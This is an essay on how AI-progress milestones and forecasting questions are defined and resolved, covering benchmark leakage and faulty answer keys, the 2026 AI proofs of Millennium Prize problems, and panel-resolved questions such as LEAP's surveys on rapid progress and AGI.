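*Montezuma's Revenge* is the best example of a test that nobody runs. A model that can work out strange puzzle games in about half as many actions as people need could probably explore 24 rooms in 100 hours. This is an inference, since the Atari game also demands good timing. Letting the model play would check it, but no large company has much to gain from doing so. The limit on SAT exams is a bigger obstacle, because meeting it would require a company to train a model without material that practically every company uses. On Manifold's *Will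 we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader predicted that nobody would bother to remove the exams "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". The market's creator decided to rely on expert opinion instead of the strict rules.

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows that Anthony had a good reason for the limit. OpenAI released this set of 500 real programming problems in 2024, after paying programmers to screen them, and it became the standard measure of AI coding. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

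Together, these two faults can make a high score a bad sign. Suppose 50 of the 500 tests reject every correct solution. A perfect programmer would then score 90%. A model that scores 95% must have passed at least 25 of the faulty tests, most likely because it had seen those problems before.

Metaculus's harder question may have a faulty answer key as well. It requires a score of at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. If that rate holds for the whole subject, an expert virologist can count on only 43% of the marks and has to guess the expected answers to the other questions.

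Question writers can guard against leaked answers by using a contest with new problems each year and requiring that the system be finished before the contest takes place. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had such a clause. Its traders argued about what should happen if OpenAI's o3 model won gold on the previous year's problems. One thought a related bet would be settled "at least in spirit" if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. Another replied that the clause plainly ruled this out. The second trader was right about the wording, and the clause is worth its inconvenience because outsiders can check a release date much more easily than the contents of a training set.

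### The first book by a computer

In 1984 an American publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations credited to a program called Racter. One passage begins, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* uses the book to show the problem with asking when an AI will first do something. If someone in 1980 had asked when an AI would first publish a work of fiction, the answer would have been 1984, but forecasters would have learned almost nothing about machines' ability to write. Racter had none of an author's skills, and people took an interest in the book only because a computer had written it.

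Even that was doubtful. In 1993 the programmer Jorn Barger argued that people had supplied most of the book's text as templates, which the program filled in.

The weakness of the form is that a single lucky or badly judged attempt is enough. Suppose that 200 teams enter machine-written stories in competitions, and that each story has a 2% chance of winning for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. The chance that at least one of them wins is

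1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

As more people try, the "first" success becomes more likely to be a fluke. A better question would be when one system will succeed in, say, eight out of ten new attempts, as assessed by judges who do not know which entries come from a machine. For scientific discoveries, Second Thoughts similarly proposes excluding results that journals accept for their novelty as AI work and waiting for several successes in different fields.

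### Precision, relevance and long lists

Chess was a precise test but turned out to be a poor guide to general intelligence. Milestones based on useful work bring back the problems of vague wording and moving baselines. Second Thoughts considered measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI could complete. But AI would soon clear every request it could handle, so the share would stay near zero however good AI became, as with the changing list of human tasks. Counting the closed requests that AI had completed without help avoids this problem, but it measures how many people use AI as well as what AI can do. Only two of the article's proposed milestones seemed to its author to be clear, relevant and hard to cheat: excelling at the Putnam competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

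Precision and relevance can conflict even for people who take scoring seriously. In his annual *State of AI Report*, the investor Nathan Benaich grades his predictions from the year before. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that Benaich counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true, and that in 2026 he gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses out of ten. Yet the last of his nine new predictions, and the one most readers will remember, is simply "AGI 2027", which nobody will be able to grade because it has no definition.

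On Metaculus, the opposite risk is that a system could meet the written criteria without deserving to be called AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets people bet on whether this will happen with the harder Metaculus question. The market is tiny, but traders gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak. Although the Metaculus question has exact criteria, the Manifold market will resolve according to whether its creator "feels comfortable" calling the system AGI.

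Supporters of narrow questions can reply that no single question needs to represent general ability. If a forecaster asks about 30 different tasks, losing one contest or having one exam leak does little harm, and the pattern of successes shows where machines are strong. *Long list of AI questions* goes further and proposes averaging a measure of progress over many benchmarks. However, it relies on a "resolution council" to estimate that average, so judges are still needed even when the individual benchmarks are precise.

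Grading a single narrow prediction can also require judgement. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* graded a prediction that AI would make a decent two-hour game from a one-paragraph description. Two AI models rated it as probably true already. Its author suspected that people had given much more help with most of the published games, but still believed, without a demonstration, that good software built around a model could meet the strict criteria.

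A long list also contains less information than its length suggests. In Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, the platform warns that correlated questions reveal less about forecasting skill than independent ones. One new model may pass ten coding tests in a week, and a forecaster who expected it will look right ten times for a single insight. If every pair of *n* questions has the same correlation ρ, the list is worth about as much as this number of independent questions:

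*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 32 questions are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones. Ten times as many questions with the same correlation would raise that only to 4.9. Choosing more varied tasks helps far more. If that lowers the correlation to 0.05, 32 questions are equivalent to about 12.5 independent ones. A list that mixes laundry, court interpreting and mathematics is therefore better than a much longer list of coding benchmarks, even though the coding benchmarks are easier to resolve.

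## The Millennium Prize milestone, 2023 to 2026

A famous open problem in mathematics avoids most of the faults of exams and games. It has no answer key for a model to memorise and no human baseline that can rise, and it can't shut down as the Loebner Prize did. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose seven such problems and offered $1 million for each. *The Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the institute wanted to record what mathematicians were struggling with and to show the public that much remained unsolved. By 2023 forecasters had begun to use the list as a test of machines, though the institute had not intended it as one. AI solved two of the problems in the autumn of 2026.

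### What forecasters expected

AI Impacts added seven new tasks to its October 2023 survey, including a Millennium Prize task. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible, as they did for the older tasks. Grace and colleagues collected about 250 forecasts for each of the 39 tasks. The Millennium Prize task was one of only six that respondents gave less than a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so their 50% date for it was later than October 2033.

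Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in LEAP, its repeated expert survey, how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median of 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave similar answers. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%.

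The experts disagreed more than the medians suggest. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". One expert instead quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. Hassabis's estimate was about two months too early, and a rival company was the first to solve one of the problems.

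### The proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

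On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced two more results. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved, with a great deal of help from AI, that the equations can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. He had also worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The second proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day.

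### An argument settled in advance

In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A critic could object that the real question is what a fluid does when left alone. Park (2026), writing for the news site Forkast, said that OpenAI had solved a version of the problem that does not qualify for the prize.

The official problem statement shows that this is wrong. In its current copy, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), the mathematician Charles Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

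| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited space | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Unlimited space | Any smooth force allowed | The flow can break down |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force allowed | The flow can break down |

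OpenAI proved versions C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. Fefferman wrote that he offered a choice of versions to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Mathematicians had studied how the versions relate long before a machine could attempt any of them, as in Tao (2013), *Localisation and Compactness Properties of the Navier–Stokes Global Regularity Problem*.

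C allows a force and A does not, so both could have been true, and OpenAI's proof left A open. The November result is stronger because a breakdown without any force refutes the matching statement about smoothness. It also proves the breakdown statement, since zero is one of the forces that C and D allow. Anyone who said in September that only the unforced problem counted was adding a condition that Fefferman had deliberately left out, although mathematicians may well consider the November result the better theorem. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, for *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he was thrilled the problem was solved.

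Even this definition needed an erratum, which requires the pressure to repeat too in the repeating case. Without that condition, a pressure that rises steadily in one direction could push the fluid along like an extra force. Wikipedia's *Talk:Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness* includes a 2010 note about a paper whose author claimed to have solved the problem through a defect in how the statement defined outside forces. Closing such a loophole is justified because a solution that depends on it adds nothing to our understanding of fluids. For five of the seven problems, the prize rules allow the institute to pay a small sum for a counterexample that shows only that the problem needs rewording, and to keep the problem open.

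### How much human help

Fefferman's statement specifies what to prove but not who or what may prove it. ESPAI's definition of HLMI requires machines to be "unaided", and it is not obvious whether OpenAI's agents were. The company's staff chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different statements to prove. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved others onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

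Although a strict judge could count all of this as help, it was mostly the kind a research manager gives, and the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. It is therefore fair to call the mathematics "unaided", but not the project as a whole. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that the paper is, by its own acknowledgement, the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

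The Riemann proof was more of a collaboration. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He acknowledged that Claude had far surpassed him by the end. A judge who insisted on "unaided" would have to decide how much choosing a promising approach contributes to proving a theorem.

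LEAP's phrase "substantially assist" makes that decision unnecessary, but someone must then judge how much the AI contributed. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviews Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP's research, about the question's rules. Five mathematicians who specialise in the field would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

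People could reasonably disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes proof meets LEAP's last condition. Without using AI, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found a way to build a breakdown from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow driven by a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents and the team of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on this work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might have managed the last step in a few more years. The condition is clearly met if it means that nobody would have produced the proof without AI by September 2026, but not if it means that nobody ever would have.

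The Riemann hypothesis raises the same problem in another form. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Mathematicians were still checking it when Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* appeared. If it is correct, people could have proved the theorem without AI. However, LEAP's condition concerns the AI's part in a particular solution, and people would not have written Alpöge's 17 million lines by hand.

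### Whose work counts

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own results on the Euler equations about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says that it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and that it later realised the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It acknowledges that they were first to solve the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force.

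Buckmaster questioned whether private material he had entered into Codex had helped OpenAI. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI admits it can't rule out an indirect contribution through anonymised data that may have helped improve its models.

None of this affects whether AI can solve a Millennium problem, since both teams used AI and the proof is valid whoever had the ideas. But the question of who had them could affect the prize. The institute's 2018 *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* requires it to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. It may then include those people in the award, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are obvious candidates. If the institute can't decide who deserves the credit,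 it may award no prize. It also keeps its deliberations confidential, so a forecaster whose question depended on the award might never learn why it was withheld.

### Solved in 2026, resolved years later

In LEAP's question, as Mayland explains the rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), it will not consider a solution until a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it.

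The date of the Navier–Stokes milestone therefore depends heavily on the rule for resolving it.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Feasible: a leading lab could do it in under a year | About September 2025 |
| Achieved: somebody has done it and made it public | 8 September 2026 |
| The institute may consider the solution, if OpenAI's own release counts as publication | September 2028 at the earliest |
| The institute takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture | 2033 or later |

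The first date follows from ESPAI's definition of feasibility, because in September 2025 OpenAI was just under a year from publishing the proof. By that definition, the task became feasible at about the time LEAP's panellists were answering their questionnaire. The last date is based on the only Millennium Prize the institute has awarded so far, which came more than seven years after the solution to the Poincaré conjecture appeared.

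OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. This doesn't necessarily stop the prize process, because the institute follows the published literature rather than accepting submissions. It normally requires publication in a refereed journal, but can relax this rule if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. The institute has also not decided what to do about the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

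LEAP's question is therefore still open in December 2026, but its 2027 part can no longer resolve to "yes", because a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. A forecaster who foresaw the events of 2026 perfectly but overlooked the two-year rule and answered 99% for 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible, while one who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics and answered 1% would get 0.0001.

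Mayland noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Many of the experts with low forecasts also mentioned it, while others doubted that AI could produce the necessary ideas. These are very different reasons for the same number. One expert might think there is a 25% chance that AI will solve a problem early enough for the institute to act by 2030, and an 80% chance that the institute will then do so. Another might reverse the two figures:

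0.25 × 0.80 = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

Both experts report the median forecast of 20%, and they will receive the same score. Only the second expected what happened in 2026.

Asking separately about the proof and the prize would have avoided this. Lean now makes the question about the proof easy to resolve. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the intended one, but for Riemann two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. A question asking for a machine-checked proof of that statement could have resolved within a day.

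### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". They argued that AI companies harm mathematics when they use famous problems as benchmarks, because rushed solutions leave no time to isolate new methods, credit earlier work and teach the ideas to others.

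The medallists accepted that AI can solve major open problems but disputed the value of the achievement, and that view is much older than OpenAI's proof. The timing of their objection makes it look like the AI effect, but they did not say that the proof had failed to meet the milestone, and they neither relabelled the achievement nor raised the standard for it.

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made the same case in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that Thurston rejected the question of how mathematicians prove theorems in favour of asking how they advance human understanding. Thurston thought mathematicians had been uneasy about the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted the result. Peter Scholze, one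 of the 25 signatories, said in June 2026 that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding (IMA, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*). Thurston's essay is better evidence because AI was already good enough at mathematics to worry people when Scholze spoke, though it had not yet solved any Millennium problem.

Mathematicians have not always acted as if understanding came first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems, and quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently (*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The signatories could have held their position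 before AI solved a Millennium problem, and at least one of them did. But their profession had little reason to insist on it while the same people produced both the hard theorems and the new ideas.

The declaration acknowledges that link, describing the solution of a famous problem as having been "a certain sign of new insights". Terence Tao, another signatory, said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics. AI may have weakened that inference, as chess machines weakened Hofstadter's. Mathematicians who examined OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. If a machine can solve a famous problem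 by combining familiar ideas, mathematicians have good reason to treat solutions as weaker evidence of new ones, and would need to examine each proof to see whether it contains any. The full Riemann proof may turn out differently.

Two philosophers, De Toffoli and Duede (2026), did raise the standard. They argue in *After Math* that AI has not really solved Navier–Stokes, because a solution needs a proof that is both logically valid and intelligible to people. They point out that valid proofs used to be intelligible too, since nobody could write an enormously complicated one without grasping its main ideas. They also quote the Clay Institute's explanation that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

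This is a good reason to want more than a machine-checked answer, but Fefferman asked only for a proof. People have also accepted human proofs that no individual fully understands. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, cites the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages by many authors. OpenAI also published a conventional paper with an outline of the argument. The objection is stronger against the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released only in Lean and admits he does not fully understand. That prize could still be delayed, because the institute requires general acceptance and mathematicians may be slow to accept a proof they can't follow. A delay would not change the answer to a question that depended only on whether AI had helped to prove the hypothesis.

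## Asking a future panel to decide

Even for the Millennium Prize problems, which are stated exactly, LEAP needed mathematicians to judge how much AI had contributed to a solution. Milestones such as AGI require far more judgement, and some question writers have stopped trying to define them completely. Instead, they write panel-resolved questions, which ask what a named person or group will say at a future date and take that verdict as the answer.

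A future panel makes a question easy to resolve, because someone only has to ask the judges. The judges can also allow for events the question writer did not foresee, such as a contest closing down or an exam's answers leaking. But forecasters have to predict how the judges will decide as well as how the technology will develop, and the judges may have raised their standard by then.

### Four kinds of hard question

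In 2019 the Parallel Forecast team launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise who would settle questions for any forecasting project on request. The founders described four kinds of question for which written rules work badly.

| Kind of question | The founders' example | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Could somebody in 2020 have built a program that became superhuman at the board game Othello only by playing itself? | What was possible, if nobody tried |
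| Similarity | How does a program that plays a new version of the video game *Dota 2* compare with one that played the old version? | Whether results on two different tests are comparable |
| Definition of terms | How much built-in knowledge can a program have before it no longer learns from first principles? | Where a boundary lies |
| Valuation | How plausible will a particular approach to AI safety look in three years? | How good or promising something is |

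The Othello question raises the same problem as the word "feasible" in the AI Impacts surveys. The founders suggested asking whether the judges would be more than 95% confident that a team with stated resources could have built the program. Stating a threshold helps because, without one, a judge could call a task either feasible or infeasible if a laboratory had an even chance of managing it.

A valuation question may have no answer apart from the judge's opinion. The founders therefore wanted evaluators whose opinions followed the evidence closely enough that forecasters would find it easier to study the evidence than to study the evaluator. Whether AGI exists is partly a valuation and partly a dispute about terms, so probably no judge meets this condition for AGI.

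### Will Nick Bostrom say that AGI exists?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. For one question, they estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had surveyed AI researchers with Müller, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar reports the median answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

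| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists (only five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the last column depends on how somebody else would judge in his place. The institute also could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. For this question, participants had to predict other forecasters' predictions of Bostrom's opinion about AI.

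Forecasts of Bostrom's opinion can differ widely from forecasts of AGI itself. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants directly for the chance of AGI by 2070, and the superforecasters' median was 13%. Nobody had forecast Bostrom's opinion for 2070, but linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 median forecasts of his opinion, among those who answered both surveys, gives about 43%.

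To compare the two figures, let *p* be the chance that AGI exists, *h* the chance that the judge says so if it does, and *f* the chance that the judge says so if it doesn't. Then

P(judge says yes) = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If Bostrom were certain to recognise AGI, *h* would be 1. With *p* at 0.13 and the total at 0.43, *f* would then be about 0.34. The superforecasters would have to believe there was about a one-in-three chance that Bostrom would announce AGI when it did not exist by the direct question's definition.

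They may have believed something like this, because that definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. Bostrom might well call a machine AGI before it had changed the economy that much. But some of the gap is probably noise. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, while 38% agreed in the same survey that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. The direct question also came without rewards or group discussion, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it.

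### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

A panel depends less on one person's health and changes of mind. LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, had 339 experts in its first three surveys, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) prefer to resolve questions with published data. If there is none, they plan to ask the panel for its best estimate when the resolution date arrives.

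A few questions are about the panel's opinion from the start. One asks what share of the expert panel will agree in 2030 that hallucination or shallow reasoning is a "serious" limitation of the best AI systems. What counts as serious could shift as errors become rarer, as "blue" did for Levari's students.

For the most ambitious question, forecasters predict what percentage of the panel will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030. Each scenario is several paragraphs long, and some of the differences between them are easy to compare.

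| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better than AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
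| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios use 2025 standards to keep the human baseline from shifting. A capability counts only if it costs no more than an appropriate professional's salary in 2025, and it should typically be as reliable as the professionals of 2025. The prizewinning novel must also meet 2025 standards.

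Dates can't settle how to weigh one capability against another, though. After the mathematical proofs of 2026, it is easy to imagine a 2030 in which AI research matches the rapid scenario while household robots match the slow one. Two panellists could then agree about what AI can do and still choose different scenarios. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, also objected that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress. Someone who expects much less still has to choose it because it is the lowest option.

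The panel may not be the same in 2030. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and the project's planned three years end in 2028. If LEAP is unavailable or its make-up changes significantly, the institute will recruit a replacement panel with the composition given in the question, including 40% computer scientists. Only 76 of the first 339 experts, or 22%, were computer scientists. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of different kinds of expert, so a replacement panel might not change the result much, but it could change the outcome of a close vote.

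### What a forecast of 23% means

On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid-progress scenario and 28% the slow one. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues instead described the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. As Bouchard pointed out, a respondent who predicts that 30% of panellists will choose a scenario gives the same answer whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share.

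The blogger titotal then worked out how far a forecast of the panel could differ from a forecast of AI. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of saying so. If it isn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" by mistake. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

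The expert believes there is a 23% chance that the outcome will be "rapid", but should forecast a 36% chance that the panel will judge it "rapid". The forecast can be higher than the belief even if the panel isn't biased towards "rapid". If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the correct forecast is still 28%, because the outcome is more likely not to be "rapid", which gives the panel more chances to err towards "rapid" than away from it.

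The same calculation works for the question LEAP asked, if 90% and 20% are the shares of panellists who would choose "rapid" in each case. The institute scores such answers by their squared error, so the best answer is again 36%, the average of the two shares weighted by how likely each case is. If the institute scored the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. Three careful experts with the same beliefs could therefore write 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on which question they thought they were answering and how they expected the institute to score it.

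Working backwards is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the published figure. If an expert followed the scoring rule and answered 23%, the belief about rapid progress satisfies

0.90*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.23

so *p* is only about 4%. With 10% errors in both directions it is about 16%.

Probably few experts did this algebra. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and this question was more than three pages long. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if the question were simply about the chance of rapid progress. The 23% average probably combines answers based on different interpretations of the question, and nobody can now separate them.

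The institute accepted the criticism of its wording and changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, defended the question itself. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct forecast would be impossible to score. He also argued that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. He added that this one question had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

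Karger is right that a panel's answer can be scored, unlike a private belief. But the example of the stubborn expert shows why one number is not enough to tell what a forecaster expects. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance of happening and that the panel would recognise it, or may expect the panel to split in half regardless of the facts.

### When most of the panel agrees that AGI exists

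Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a simpler kind of panel question, which LEAP asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Participants estimated how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

For this question, AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

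- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such people do. The comparison is with performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Like the 2019 date in Zhang and colleagues' definition of HLMI, the 2025 date fixes the human performance that machines are compared with. In the bookkeeping example, the machine would have to beat a very good bookkeeper of 2025 who uses the tools of 2025, however much better bookkeepers become. Occupations that appear later have no 2025 performance to compare with, so a sensible panellist would leave them out.

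The rest of the definition is partly strict and partly lenient. The 90th percentile is much harder to reach than the level of Zhang and colleagues' median worker, and the 90% threshold applies within every occupation, so success in law can't make up for failure in accounting. But the cost condition would allow a machine that costs $500 an hour to replace a lawyer who costs $100, so AGI could exist by this definition while most employers still found people cheaper.

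The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives only a rough overall forecast, but it shows the difference:

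| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% |

On a straight line between the last two rows, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058.

A footnote to the same announcement defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition omits the panel's vote, the cost limit and the 2025 baseline, and replaces the 90th percentile with the best person in the world.

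### A panel whose standard rises

A written baseline fixes the standard only if the panellists apply it. With a baseline of 2025, a panellist in 2050 has to imagine a good lawyer of 2025, but few people will remember exactly how good such lawyers were. The panellist may compare the machine with the lawyers of 2050 without noticing.

titotal's numbers can show what this does to a forecast. Suppose that by 2030 the panel has become used to AI that would have astonished it in 2025. If progress is rapid by the original description, the panel now has only a 60% chance of saying so. If progress isn't rapid, the chance of a mistaken "rapid" falls to 5%. The same expert, who still believes in a 23% chance of rapid progress, should now forecast

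0.23 × 0.60 + 0.77 × 0.05 ≈ 0.18

The forecast falls from 36% to 18% although the expert has not changed a single belief about AI.

For a question about dates, the effect depends on how fast the standard rises compared with the technology. Imagine a scale on which the best AI system starts 40 points below the panel's standard in 2026 and gains 4 points a year. If the standard rises by *r* points a year, the machine closes the gap at a rate of 4 − *r*, so the panel agrees after

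*T* = 40 / (4 − *r*) years

| Yearly rise in the panel's standard | Years until the panel agrees | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 2036 |
| 1 point | 13 | 2039 |
| 2 points | 20 | 2046 |
| 3 points | 40 | 2066 |
| 4 points | Never | – |

The machine meets the 2026 standard in 2036 in every row. A forecaster sure of that could still honestly answer 2046 or 2066, depending on how they expect the panel to behave. LEAP's median of 2050 may partly reflect an expectation that the panel will be reluctant. LEAP didn't ask about the technology separately, so readers can't tell how much from the published figures.

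The experiments on raised standards suggest that judges are most likely to shift on borderline cases, so it is extreme to assume that a panel's standard will rise as fast as the technology for decades. Standards can also fall. Panelists who hear the word "AGI" in every product launch may start to use it loosely, and would then agree too early that AGI has arrived.

### Would today's judges agree?

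Experts were already arguing in 2026 about whether AGI existed, which gives some idea of how a panel might divide. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it did. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they considered three levels of evidence: basic literacy and conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that the third was not necessary for AGI because few humans reach it.

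Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this conclusion depends on weakening the term "AGI". It originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, they wrote, and high scores on known tests don't establish that. Each side accuses the other of moving the standard. Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure just beyond it, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the optimists have lowered the standard to what machines can already do.

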